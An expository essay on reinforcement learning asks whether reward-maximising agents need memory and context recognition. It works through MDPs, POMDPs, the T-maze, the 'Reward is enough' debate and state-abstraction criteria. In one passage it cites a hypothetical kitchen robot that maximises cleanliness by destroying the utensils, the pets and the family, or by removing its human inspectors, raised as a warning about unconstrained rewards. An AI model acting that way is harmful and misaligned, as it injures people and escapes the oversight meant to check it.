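# Whether Memory and Context Recognition Are Required for Reward-Maximising Learning

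## Agents, rewards, observations and kinds of memory

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Typical textbook problems are finding the way through a maze and deciding how much stock a shop should order each day. The best action often depends on circumstances, some of which the system may be unable to observe when it chooses. This suggests that a successful learner must recognise its situation and remember what it can no longer observe. Whether it must is partly a mathematical question, and the answer depends on how a few terms are defined.

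An agent is whatever chooses the actions, usually a computer program, and its environment is everything it acts on. The two interact in a loop. In the version Jamieson teaches in a University of Washington course, the agent observes the state, selects an action and receives a reward. The environment then moves to a new state, and the loop starts again. The reward is a single number.

The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, the return is $r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots$ At $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35. Both the agent's choices and the environment's responses may be random, so the agent tries to maximise the expected return, the average over all possible outcomes. It may do well to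 accept a low reward now if the action leads to higher rewards later.

The state is everything about the present that matters for predicting future states and rewards. An observation is what the agent's sensors deliver at one step, and it may reveal all or only part of the state. The history is the sequence of observations and actions up to the present. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance. In general, a policy can depend on the whole history. A memoryless policy depends only on the current observation, so it gives the same action probabilities after any two histories that end in the same observation.

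### When the agent sees the state

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model of a problem in which the agent sees the full state at every step. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, builds it from a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each transition, a table of transition probabilities and a probability for each possible starting state. The table matters most here. For each state and action it gives the chance of every possible next state, and it has no column for anything earlier:

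$$\Pr(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,s_{t-1},a_{t-1},\dots,s_0)=\Pr(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

This is the Markov property. Lecture slides from Tulane University put it in practical terms: whoever knows the state can throw the history away.

In the shop example, the state is the number of items in stock and the action is the size of today's order. If tomorrow's demand does not depend on last week's sales, the shopkeeper needs only the stock count and no record of how it came about. If it does depend on them, the stock count alone is not a state in the required sense, and the modeller must include last week's sales in the state.

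Grand-Clément sorts policies into nested classes. The widest contains every rule that maps a history to probabilities over actions. The next contains the rules that use only the current state and the time step, followed by those that use only the current state. The smallest contains those that always choose the same action in the same state. With ten states and four actions, this last class has $4^{10}$ members, about a million, while the number of possible histories grows without limit. One might expect searching only the smallest class to yield less reward.

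Every finite MDP with discounted return has at least one deterministic, memoryless policy that achieves the highest expected return of any policy from every starting state. Szepesvári calls this result the fundamental theorem in the lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* because so much of the theory follows from it.

The reason is that the state already contains all that matters. Write $v(s)$ for the best expected return obtainable from state $s$. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

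$$v(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\bigr].$$

An agent with perfect recall may have reached $s$ by a long route, but it still has to pick an action or choose among several at random with certain probabilities. The sum in the equation gives the value of each action when the best possible play follows, and it depends on the state and the action but not on the route. Remembering the route can therefore change only the probabilities, and a random choice is never worth more on average than the best action it includes. Grand-Clément's proof repeats this step along the agent's path until discounting has shrunk the remainder to nothing, which shows that the agent gets at most $v(s)$. An agent that simply takes the best action in each state gets exactly $v(s)$, so it needs neither memory of its route nor randomisation to do as well as possible.

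Szepesvári proves this by counting visits. For any policy, no matter how it uses the past, he adds up over all time steps the discounted probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. Multiplying each total by the matching reward and summing the results gives the expected return. He then constructs a memoryless policy that chooses $a$ in $s$ in the same proportion as the original did overall. From the same start, this policy has the same totals and therefore the same return. So in an MDP, an agent with memory cannot produce any discounted pattern of visits that a memoryless agent could not.

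The theorem assumes, among other things, that the goal is to maximise expected return. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies an objective that combines the mean and variance of the total reward over a fixed number of steps. The optimal policy for this objective can depend on the sum of the rewards so far, even though the agent always observes the state. Even when the goal is expected return, a deadline can make the best action in a given state depend on how much time is left. Grand-Clément handles this by giving each time step its own copy of the states, so that the state includes the time. With infinitely many actions, there may be no optimal policy. In Szepesvári's example, action number $a$ gives a reward of $1-1/a$, so a higher-numbered action always gives a slightly larger reward.

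Nor does the theorem rule out optimal policies that do use memory. It guarantees only that some optimal policy does without.

### When the agent sees only part of it

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a Markov decision process in which the agent receives observations instead of the states themselves. *Learning to Remember the Past by Learning to Predict the Future* (Lambrechts, 2025) defines it by adding a set of observations and a probability $O(o\mid s)$ of receiving observation $o$ in state $s$. The history becomes $h_t=(o_0,a_0,o_1,\dots,o_t)$, which does not include the states, and a general policy maps such histories to probabilities over actions. The states still have the Markov property, but the observations may not, because the same observation can be followed by different outcomes and earlier observations may indicate which one to expect.

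An MDP is the special case of a POMDP in which every observation identifies the state, so only some POMDPs require an agent to remember past observations. AIhub's *Memory traces in reinforcement learning* (2025) is therefore too sweeping when it claims that an agent in a POMDP has to do so. *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade, 2025) makes the same claim but softens it in the next sentence, which says that acting on the latest observation is "generally" not enough.

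In an MDP, there is always a single memoryless policy that maximises the value of every state simultaneously. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) notes that this is not guaranteed in POMDPs, where the state is only partially observable.

Treating the entire history as the state turns a POMDP into an MDP. So does using a sufficient summary of the history, such as the belief state, which is the probability of each possible underlying state given the history. The best policy then depends only on the current "state", but the agent has to keep that state in memory because its sensors don't supply it. Whether a policy counts as memoryless therefore depends on what the sensors supply.

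### The T-maze

The T-maze, which the literature traces to a 2001 paper by Bakker, is a simple, standard test of memory. The agent enters a corridor at its left end and immediately sees a red or green signal. Red means that the reward is up at the far end, and green means that it is down. The agent then walks along the corridor, where it can no longer see the signal, and reaches a junction where it has to turn up or down. The junction looks the same whichever colour the signal was.

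*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) describes one implementation, in which the two layouts are equally likely. The agent has four actions, one for each compass direction. It observes a string of four binary digits. Two identify the layout and are set only on the first square, one marks the corridor, and one marks the junction.

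*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) defines the maze's state as the layout (Up or Down) together with the agent's position. If the junction is ten steps from the start, there are 13 positions, including the two arms, and therefore 26 states. AIhub's version of the maze has only four observations to cover all its states.

The layout is an example of a context, a feature of the situation that changes which action is best. In the T-maze, the context is visible for one step and then hidden. At the junction, two states that call for opposite actions produce the same observation. This is usually called aliasing, which means treating two situations as the same, either because they look the same or because the agent's own representation merges them. The corridor squares also alias one another, but the best action in all of them is to keep going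 right, so confusing them doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

If the signal in the maze stayed lit all the way along, "go right in the corridor, then up on red and down on green" would be an optimal policy, deterministic and memoryless, much as in the MDP theorem. If the light goes out after the first square, no memoryless policy can follow that rule, because the observation at the junction no longer includes the colour. Always turning up succeeds in one layout and fails in the other. The two versions of the maze have the same rewards and walls and differ only in what the agent observes. AIhub's article reports that standard algorithms such as Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action, fail on the T-maze because their designers built them for MDPs, where the current observation is enough.

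### Three things called memory

Researchers use "memory" loosely. In *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024) found that some papers apply the term to handling a fixed stretch of recent input, others reserve it for using information from before that stretch, and others use it to mean the ability to adapt to new environments. Much of the confusion about whether learning requires memory comes from using one word for things that are stored in different places and serve different purposes.

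Learned parameters are the values or network weights that training changes. In the T-maze, they encode the rule that red means up. An agent whose parameters never change has learned nothing, at least in the ordinary sense of training, so learning trivially requires this kind of memory. But once training has ended, the parameters are the same at the junction whether the current episode's signal was red or green, so they cannot by themselves determine which way to turn.

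Learning algorithms may also keep records during training. An eligibility trace is a fading record of the states the agent recently visited and the actions it took. When a reward arrives, the algorithm uses the trace to spread credit among those states and actions, and adjusts the parameters. Other algorithms store past experience and reuse it for repeated updates. Algorithms normally use these records only to update the parameters, not to choose actions, so deleting them after training does not change the agent's behaviour.

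Internal memory is information about the history that the agent carries from step to step and uses in choosing actions. In the T-maze it holds the fact that *today* the signal was red. The simplest form is a window of the last few observations, which has to reach back over the whole corridor to be of any use at the junction. Eberhard and colleagues propose a running average instead, the memory trace

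$$z_t=\lambda z_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)y_t,$$

where $y_t$ is the current observation, coded as a vector, and $\lambda$ sets how slowly the past fades. With $\lambda=0.9$, a signal seen ten steps ago still has a weight of about 0.035 in the trace, which is faint but enough in principle to tell red from green. The inspiration was the eligibility trace, which they remark "can also be interpreted as a type of memory". The arithmetic is similar and the role is different, because the memory trace goes to the policy as an input while the eligibility trace goes to the learning algorithm.

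A recurrent neural network, which feeds part of its own output back into itself at the next step, learns what information to carry forward. Lambrechts writes its internal state as $z=f_\theta(h)$. In this notation, the two kinds of memory are the learned parameters $\theta$, which are fixed once training is over, and the internal memory $z$, which changes with every new observation. A transformer that rereads a long stretch of past input also has internal memory in this sense, even if it compresses nothing.

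Cherepanov and colleagues distinguish declarative memory, which serves within a single episode, from procedural memory, which carries skills across episodes or environments. This distinction is close to the one between internal memory and learned parameters, but not identical, since a recurrent network can keep its internal state from one episode to the next. Parameters that keep changing during an episode may also come to hold information about the current history, in which case they function as internal memory.

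They also treat memory and credit assignment (working out which earlier actions led to a reward) as one ability, because both connect events across time. That may be reasonable for testing agents, but the two should be separated when the question is what an agent needs in order to act well. In the T-maze with the signal lit throughout, the reward still arrives only at the end, so the learning algorithm has to connect early steps with a late reward, but the trained agent needs no internal memory. The dispute is about whether an agent needs information about the current history when it chooses an action.

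## The argument that maximising reward requires context and memory

In the T-maze, an agent that forgets the colour of the signal misses the reward half the time. A much broader claim is that the natural world is full of such situations, so anything that does well in it must recognise contexts and remember them. Silver, Singh and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind give a much-discussed informal version in *Reward is enough* (2021). They propose that intelligence and its many abilities serve the single purpose of maximising reward.

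Their main examples are a squirrel and a kitchen robot. A squirrel that minimises its hunger needs perception to identify good nuts and memory to recall where it cached them. A robot whose reward measures cleanliness has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones and recall where the utensils are. They conclude that in environments as complex as these, "any behaviour that maximises reward must necessarily exhibit those abilities".

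Silver and colleagues devote separate sections to perception, language, imitation and several other abilities, but they only name memory in a list of further abilities for the reader to consider. Even in their two examples, they write that the squirrel and the robot "must presumably" have it. Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), complains that they offer no specific evidence and only repeat that the observed solutions are consistent with their thesis. This complaint applies to memory, because we would expect to see well-fed squirrels that remember their caches whether memory is necessary or merely one good way of finding food. A defender has to show that no squirrel could do as well without memory, and that requires explicit premises.

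### The argument in four premises

1. The best action differs between situations.
2. An agent's choices can depend on the situation only if its observation or its internal memory does.
3. The current observation does not always show which situation the agent is in.
4. The history does.

An agent may face two situations that look the same but require different actions. To act correctly in both, it must choose differently, so some input to its choice must differ. The observation is the same, so the difference must be in the agent's internal memory, which holds information from its history. If the observation did show the difference, the agent would still have to respond to the context, but it could do so from the observation alone.

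The premise that the best action differs between the two situations should be strengthened to say that no single action is best in both. Suppose left and right are equally good in one situation and only left is good in the other. The sets of best actions differ, but an agent that always goes left still maximises reward.

Silver and colleagues mention a jammed door that opens only on the $n$th attempt. The number of attempts so far is part of the state. The closed door looks the same each time, so its appearance doesn't reveal that number, but the history contains it. However, if what lies behind the door is worth $n$ pushes, the best action is always to push, so counting attempts doesn't get the agent in any sooner.

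For the argument to hold, the two situations also have to arise. A kitchen robot that hangs the ladle on the same hook after every use never has to work out where it left the ladle, because its learned parameters can contain the hook's position. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, rejects the claim that a robot which maximises cleanliness must have all the listed abilities ("No, it must not"). He argues that it could instead destroy the utensils, the pets and the family, and the kitchen would stay clean for good. He intends this as a warning about rewards without constraints, but it also applies to memory, because the robot would have no utensil locations to recall.

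A defender can answer that the robot would first have to find and identify everything it destroyed. Silver and colleagues also suggest measuring cleanliness by occasional human inspection, and a robot that had removed the inspectors might collect no further reward. Both answers are fair, but they depend on details of the kitchen and the reward. The abilities a task requires depend on all the ways the environment allows an agent to earn the reward, including those its designer overlooked.

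An agent's choices can depend on its situation only through its observation or internal memory, which is close to true by definition. If both are the same in two situations, the policy's action probabilities are the same too. An agent that chooses at random will sometimes choose correctly in both situations by luck.

A soft robotic gripper is consistent with this argument, even though the same command to close produces different grips on a cup and a plate. Silver and colleagues count an agent's body as part of its environment, so the agent's action is the command. The same command is best for both objects, so the agent doesn't need to tell them apart.

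The argument also requires only a minimal kind of memory, in which something inside the agent differs between the situations and affects its choice. One bit is enough in the T-maze, and the premises don't imply that the agent pictures the signal or knows that it is remembering.

The premise that the observation hides the difference fails when the observation shows everything relevant. Glukhov mentions a set of matchboxes that can learn Hexapawn, a board game with six pawns, by associating each move in each position with the probability of winning. The matchbox player has to distinguish positions, but the board shows these directly, so the player can ignore the earlier moves. It retains only learned parameters from past games.

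The squirrel is not an entirely clear example of the need for memory. In *The socioeconomics of food hoarding in wild squirrels*, Robin and Jacobs describe a range of strategies, from defending a single larder to scattering caches and protecting them using memory and smell. The strategy depends on the physical environment. A squirrel with a larder has only one place to remember, and the smell of a buried nut is a present observation that can partly replace memory.

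Scientific American's *Do Squirrels Remember Where They Buried Their Nuts?* describes a 1991 experiment in which Jacobs and her team gave eight hand-raised grey squirrels ten nuts each to bury in the same enclosure. When the squirrels returned several days later, they retrieved twice as many of their own nuts as nuts buried by another squirrel. They also took a different path from the one they took when burying the nuts, which Jacobs regards as evidence that they remembered the locations. This is good evidence that squirrels use memory and benefit from it. But the squirrels also found nuts they had not buried, so a squirrel can get some of its food without remembering where it is.

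Finally, the history may be uninformative. If the signal in the T-maze is broken and stays dark, each possible history is as likely in one layout as in the other. An agent with perfect recall then succeeds half the time, the same as an agent that always turns upward. If the signal works but shows the wrong colour in one episode out of five, remembering it raises the success rate from 50% to 80%.

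Silver and colleagues discuss a similar case in which an agent meets others whose strategies it cannot identify in advance, so it has to behave in a way that works reasonably well against all of them. If it meets the same opponent repeatedly, remembering the opponent's earlier moves becomes worthwhile because they may reveal the strategy. The agent's history also depends on its own actions. A robot that has never opened a drawer, for example, has no history from which to learn what is inside. The premise should therefore be that the agent can obtain a history that reveals the difference.

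### The cost of confusing two contexts

The premises show that an agent that confuses two contexts loses some reward, but not how much. Suppose context 1 occurs with probability $p$ and context 2 with probability $1-p$. In context 1, action A's expected return is higher than action B's by $D_1$, and in context 2, B's is higher than A's by $D_2$. These returns include the later consequences of each action.

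An agent that cannot tell the contexts apart has to choose A with the same probability $q$ in both. Compared with an agent that always knows the context, its expected loss is

$$L(q)=p(1-q)D_1+(1-p)\,q\,D_2.$$

This is a straight line in $q$, so its lowest point is at one of the ends. Always choosing A loses $(1-p)D_2$, and always choosing B loses $pD_1$. The smallest possible loss is therefore

$$L_{\min}=\min\bigl(pD_1,\;(1-p)D_2\bigr).$$

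With both gaps equal to 1 and $p=0.5$, the agent loses 0.5 per decision whatever it does. With $p=0.95$, it can always choose A and lose only 0.05.

Now suppose that recognising the context reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, perhaps because it takes time or energy. At $p=0.5$, recognition prevents a loss of 0.5, so the agent gains 0.4 overall. At $p=0.95$, it prevents a loss of only 0.05, so the agent gets more reward by ignoring the context. With both gaps at 1, recognition increases net reward only when $p$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9.

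Rarity alone does not justify ignoring a context, because the stakes matter too:

| $p$ | $D_1$ | $D_2$ | Best fixed action | Loss without recognition | Loss with recognition at a cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | A or B | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | A | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 10 | A | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 30 | B | 0.95 | 0.1 |

In the last row, context 2 is so dangerous that an agent unable to recognise it should always act as if it were in that context. For example, an animal that can't tell crocodiles from logs may do best to stay out of the water.

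Recognition may also be unreliable. If the agent follows its judgement and is wrong a fraction $e$ of the time in either context, its total loss is the reward lost to recognition plus $e\,(pD_1+(1-p)D_2)$. With $p=0.5$, $D_1=D_2=1$ and 0.1 lost to recognition, trying to recognise the context is worthwhile as long as the agent is wrong less than 40% of the time.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) discuss this trade-off between the harm from misperception and the time and risk involved in gathering information. In their example, a young animal with sharp eyes benefits from assessing a threat before deciding whether to fight or flee. As its eyesight worsens, assessment takes longer and becomes riskier, so it may do better to flee at once. They argue that an agent adapts to such changes more readily if it receives a separate reward for each objective, because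 combining the rewards into a single number fixes the trade-off in advance.

A defender can reply that the penalty for looking may vary with the state while the reward remains a single number. At $p=0.5$ and gaps of 1, the best policy is to look when the penalty is below 0.5 and not to look when it is above. The quality of the animal's eyesight is then itself a context to which the best policy responds. This reply is sound for an animal that already follows the best policy, but it does not answer Vamplew and colleagues' point about how quickly an agent can adapt.

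Glukhov raises a more basic difficulty: the benefits and drawbacks of perception have no common unit. Someone has to define the trade-off for each agent and environment, which he considers the kind of specialised problem that Silver and colleagues hoped to avoid. This is a real problem for a designer choosing a reward. It matters less for the argument that maximising reward requires context recognition, because that argument starts from an agent whose reward is already a single number.

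Glukhov's own example fits the formula. A web-building spider has rather poor eyesight and an excellent sense of touch and vibration. Better eyes might help it catch more prey, but in its environment they would take too many resources to maintain, so maximising reward can favour an agent that perceives less.

Memory can make it worthwhile to check a context that lasts. Suppose again that $p=0.95$ and the gaps are 1, but that the same context holds for ten decisions in a row and the agent can identify it only by looking, which reduces reward by 0.1. Ignoring the context loses 0.5 in total, and looking every time loses 1. Looking once and remembering the answer loses only 0.1, if storing it is free. An agent without memory should therefore ignore the context, while one with memory should look once. Memory increases reward here even though the agent could look again at any time.

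### Three meanings of "required"

Whether a small loss of reward matters depends on what "required" means. Suppose the signal in a T-maze is red in 95% of episodes, and red means that the upper arm is correct. The correct arm gives a reward of 1 and the wrong arm gives nothing. Without discounting, an agent that remembers the signal earns an average of 1 per episode, while the best memoryless policy, which always takes the upper arm, earns 0.95.

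Reaching the exact optimum in this maze requires memory, since 0.95 is less than 1. Memory would still be required if the signal were green only once in a million episodes. On this reading, any loss from lacking memory is enough, provided that it exceeds any reward lost by remembering. The claim that maximising reward requires memory can therefore be true even when memory makes almost no difference to the reward.

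The exact optimum also depends on which agents are being compared. Silver and colleagues assume that an agent's machinery limits it, for instance through a computer's memory or the number of neurons in a brain. If a machine has no room to store the colour, the program that earns the most reward on that machine does not store it, though a larger machine could earn more.

Whether an agent needs memory to earn reward above a threshold depends on the threshold and on how often each colour appears. An agent that has to earn at least 0.9 can do without memory when red appears 95% of the time, but not when the two colours are equally common. Silver and colleagues define a good agent as one that "performs well at maximising cumulative reward", without saying how well, so their claim that a good agent will have the relevant abilities is incomplete without a threshold. Some theorems do specify a threshold,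 and show that an agent must have memory if its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy, is sufficiently low.

Glukhov's example of a bee trapped behind a window shows that a simple rule may be enough when the threshold for success is low. The bee flies towards the light, which generally helps it leave dark places but works poorly against glass. Some bees still escape by luck before they starve, so the rule is enough if success only requires that some bees get out, but not if they must get out quickly and reliably.

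In the remaining sense, something is "required" if the agent can't learn in feasible time without it. A good policy may exist that the agent has no realistic chance of finding. A trained agent can do without stored experience and eligibility traces, but using them during training may cut learning time from a year to a day.

Vamplew and colleagues make a similar distinction in defending separate rewards for separate objectives. They accept that a single reward is enough for an agent to develop knowledge, learning and imitation, and claim only that several rewards may make this more efficient. They also describe a team of rovers searching for signs of life on another planet. The task would be extremely hard to learn from one reward at the end of the mission, but far easier with smaller rewards for activities that tend to lead to success. How long learning takes therefore depends on the reward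 signal as well as the agent's memory.

Rare contexts are especially hard to learn. If a context occurs in one episode out of a thousand, a learner needs about 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, and more episodes to discover which action is right.

### Attaining the highest reward and training on reward

A "reward-maximising agent" can mean an agent that attains the highest possible reward or one that a training algorithm has adjusted to increase its reward. The four premises apply only to the first kind. A Q-learning agent whose policy uses only the current observation can train indefinitely in the balanced T-maze and still reach the correct arm only half the time. An agent with a recurrent network can store the colour, but after training it may still be an agent that always turns upward. To infer whether an agent remembers, we therefore need to know how well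 it performs, not just that it was trained on reward.

An agent can also succeed without learning. Silver and colleagues give the example of a newborn gazelle that may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions. Evolution has to supply that knowledge in advance, much as an engineer might set a robot's parameters by hand.

Silver and colleagues separate the two claims. Their main hypothesis is about what maximising reward involves for any kind of agent. They add a conjecture that powerful learning agents in rich environments will develop the relevant abilities in practice. They reason that if an agent can keep adjusting its behaviour to earn more reward, any ability that its environment repeatedly requires must eventually appear. That condition is strong, because an agent with no internal memory cannot keep improving in the T-maze. They offer no guarantee about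 how much experience learning takes, and they acknowledge that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

Glukhov doubts that optimising expected reward in a local context would lead an agent to store important facts about its own history that matter only rarely. A defender can answer that remembering a fact that proves useful later raises the return, so the best policy stores it whenever the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. This answers the objection for an agent that reaches the optimum, but a learner may need such facts too rarely to discover that it should store them.

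Glukhov also argues that an agent is unsafe if it cannot recognise that its environment differs substantially from the one it trained in. If the new environment never occurs in training, its probability in the two-context formula is zero, so failing to recognise it loses no training reward. The agent may still detect the change as a by-product of something else it has learned, but the argument from reward does not prove that it must.

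Changes in the reward raise the same issue. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that learned from a single reward combining travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use. When fuel prices rise sharply, its engineers must redefine the reward and the car must relearn its policy. An agent that had tracked the four quantities separately could adjust their weights and switch to a suitable policy at once. But during the original training, the single reward gave the car no incentive to learn how it should drive if fuel became expensive.

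A defender can treat the fuel price as part of the environment. Silver and colleagues have in mind a single long stream of experience in which conditions keep changing, so a car would encounter cheap and expensive fuel many times. The price would then be a context that the best policy responds to, and the car would have to remember the price if it saw it only at the pump. Vamplew and colleagues also cite hunger, because food is worth more to a hungry animal. The same reply applies, since the animal's body counts as part of the environment. But the conclusion then depends on how the problem is described, because the car needs to remember the fuel price only if the modeller allows it to change.

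## Which differences between situations an agent must recognise

A kitchen robot's camera may capture everything the robot needs, along with many irrelevant details. The robot should treat a dirty plate differently from a clean one, but it can usually ignore the plate's shadow. Because the dirt and the shadow are both visible, the robot can tell these situations apart without memory, but it still needs a rule, built in or learned, for which visible differences to act on.

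A state abstraction is a mapping $\phi$ that groups states so that the agent treats each group as one state. Every useful abstraction keeps some distinctions and discards others, so the claim that an agent "needs abstraction" is ambiguous. It can mean that the agent must distinguish situations that call for different actions, which is the conclusion of the argument from reward. It can also mean that the agent must ignore all other differences. An agent that already has an optimal policy does not need to ignore anything, since it could store a separate action for every state. If ignoring detail is necessary, it must be because storage or learning time is limited.

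### Distinctions needed for acting well

Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, call a feature of the state "policy irrelevant" if ignoring it merges only states that share an optimal action. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. A group $G$ passes the test if

$$\exists a\;\;\forall s\in G\;\;\forall a':\quad Q^*(s,a)\ge Q^*(s,a').$$

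Jong and Stone apply the test to Taxi, a standard toy problem in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid collects a passenger and drives to one of four destinations. There are 25 taxi positions, five passenger locations (four stops or inside the taxi) and four destinations, which gives 500 states. Before pickup, the destination does not affect where the taxi should drive, so ignoring it merges 400 states into 100. Once the passenger is on board, the destination matters everywhere except in four squares at the bottom of the grid, where the layout of the walls makes driving north optimal for every destination.

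The list of differences an agent must recognise is not always unique. Suppose left and right are both optimal in state A, right and straight on in state B, and left and straight on in state C. Any two of these states share an optimal action, but no action is optimal in all three. The agent has to separate one state from the other two, and any of the three will do. Jong and Stone mention a similar case in which the state contains two copies of an essential variable, and an agent can ignore either copy but not both.

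### Five abstractions, from finest to coarsest

When grouping states, a designer may want to preserve more than the best action. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) combines earlier proposals into one scheme with five criteria for merging states. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) restates the criteria and their guarantees.

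The finest criterion preserves the model. Two states may share a group only if each action has the same expected reward in both and the same probability of leading to each group:

$$R(s_1,a)=R(s_2,a),\qquad \sum_{s'\in G}P(s'\mid s_1,a)=\sum_{s'\in G}P(s'\mid s_2,a)\quad\text{for every action }a\text{ and group }G.$$

This relation is called bisimulation. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, by Dean and Givan, gives an algorithm that takes any initial partition of the states and finds the coarsest refinement in which the transition condition holds. If the states in each initial group have the same rewards, the result is a bisimulation. The algorithm splits a group whenever its members differ in their chance of reaching another group, and stops when no such differences remain.

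Suppose a robot arm with 50 possible positions works in front of a television that plays a loop of 1,000 frames, giving 50,000 combinations of position and frame. If the frame affects neither the arm nor the reward, bisimulation reduces these combinations to 50 groups. The agent can therefore preserve the model in this sense without modelling everything it sees.

The next criterion requires only that each action have the same value in both states under every policy. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and one state gives a reward of 0.9 now while the other gives a reward of 1 at the next step, whatever the agent does. This criterion merges the two states because the rewards are worth the same after discounting, while bisimulation separates them because their immediate rewards differ. "Every policy" has to mean every policy that acts the same way in all the states of a group, because otherwise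 a policy could act differently in two bisimilar states and give them different values.

A coarser criterion treats two situations as the same if they have equal values under optimal play. For example, two corridors might each lead to a room with two drawers. In one room both drawers contain a prize, and in the other only the left drawer does. An agent that always chooses well gets the same return from either corridor, so this criterion treats the corridors as the same. The criterion based on every policy distinguishes them, because an agent that always opens the right drawer would find a prize in only one of the rooms.

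The remaining criteria concern the best action. One requires the states in a group to have the same best action with the same value, but lets the values of inferior actions differ. The coarsest requires only that they have the same best action. If going left is best in two states, it could merge them even if going left brings a return of 1 in one state and 3 in the other.

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the differences with a small grid world. Its state consists of two coordinates, a colour and a counter, and the last two can each take $d$ values. One action advances the counter for a reward of −1, and another advances the colour for a reward of −1 minus the current colour number. An abstraction that preserves optimal values can ignore the counter but must keep the colour, because the colour affects the reward for the colour action. An abstraction that preserves only the best action and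 its value can ignore the colour too. With $d=10$, each location has 100 states originally, 10 under the first abstraction and 1 under the second. The coarsest abstraction also discards one of the two coordinates, and planning with it produces a suboptimal policy.

Planning here means building a smaller MDP from the groups and solving it. After each step, Q-learning instead moves its value estimate for the current group and action towards

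$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(\phi(s'),a').$$

Walsh and colleagues give these guarantees:

| What states in a group have in common | Planning on the groups | Q-learning on the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transition probabilities | Optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Every action's value under every policy | Optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Every action's optimal value | Optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
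| The best action and its value | Optimal policy | Estimates may not converge unless the behaviour during learning is fixed, but the resulting policy is optimal |
| The best action only | Can be suboptimal | Can converge to a suboptimal policy |

The result in the fourth row is weaker because the values of the inferior actions differ within a group. The learner therefore estimates an average, which shifts whenever the agent starts visiting the states in different proportions. The average stays below the value of the best action, which is the same throughout the group.

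### When acting well is easier than learning

Jong and Stone give an example in which the coarsest grouping can express an optimal policy but Q-learning on it goes wrong. The agent chooses between actions A and B twice, and rewards are not discounted. At the start, A gives no reward and leads to a rich room, while B gives a reward of 1 and leads to a poor room. In the rich room, both actions give 3. In the poor room, A gives nothing and B gives 1. The best return is therefore 3 if the agent starts with A and 2 if it starts with B.

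B is an optimal action in both rooms, so the coarsest criterion merges them. The policy "A at the start, then B" is still available and earns the maximum of 3. An agent that follows it doesn't need to know which room it is in.

A Q-learner that merges the rooms has only one estimate for both. If it has visited them equally often, it values B there at 2, the average of 3 and 1. At the start it then values A at $0+2=2$ and B at $1+2=3$, the reverse of their true values, so it chooses B and earns 2. As it visits the poor room more often, its estimate for the merged room falls towards 1. This lowers the values of A and B at the start equally, so B stays ahead by 1 and more experience does not correct the mistake.

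A learner that compared whole episodes would not have this problem. The merged states allow four deterministic policies. The two that start with A earn 3, B followed by B earns 2, and B followed by A earns 1. Walsh and colleagues also note that methods that search policies directly may still work with the coarsest abstraction. The additional distinction is therefore necessary for Q-learning, which estimates an action's value partly from the estimated value of the state it leads to, but not for every learning method.

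Ignoring the destination in Taxi also merges states with different values, since some journeys are longer than others. This should do no harm before the pick-up, because nothing the taxi does then changes the destination, and averaging over destinations shifts the values of all sensible routes to the passenger equally. In the two-room example, however, the agent's first action determines which of the merged states it enters, and averaging their values hides the consequence of that action.

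Jong and Stone avoid the problem by confining each abstraction to an option, a small policy that the agent follows for several steps before returning to its main policy. The option ignores the irrelevant variable while it runs. When it ends, the learner adds the estimated value of the full state the agent has reached, which restores the difference between a rich room and a poor one. The main policy keeps every distinction between states and can learn to avoid options that ignore too much.

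Finding out which differences matter can take more experience than learning the task. In one run of 50 episodes on the two-room problem, Jong and Stone's Q-learner valued action A at 3.00 and action B at 2.60 in the rich room, although both are worth 3. A therefore looked like the only best action there, while B was best in the poor room, so the agent appeared to need to tell the rooms apart. Jong and Stone used statistical tests on 25 independent runs to remove such false distinctions. In Taxi, each run took about 75,000 steps to converge. An abstraction found this way comes too late to help with the original task, so its benefit comes from reuse in similar tasks. Walsh and colleagues give the same justification for the effort of finding abstractions based on optimal values.

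### Merging states that are nearly the same

Exact criteria are often useless in practice because no two states match exactly. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore allow a group to contain states whose optimal values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for each action. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that plans on the groups loses at most

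$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

from any starting state, compared with an optimal agent.

The proof has three steps. Averaging within groups can distort the estimated value of an action by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The planner may overestimate a poor action and underestimate the best one, each by up to that amount, so a single wrong choice loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The agent may make such a choice at every step, and summing the discounted losses gives another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

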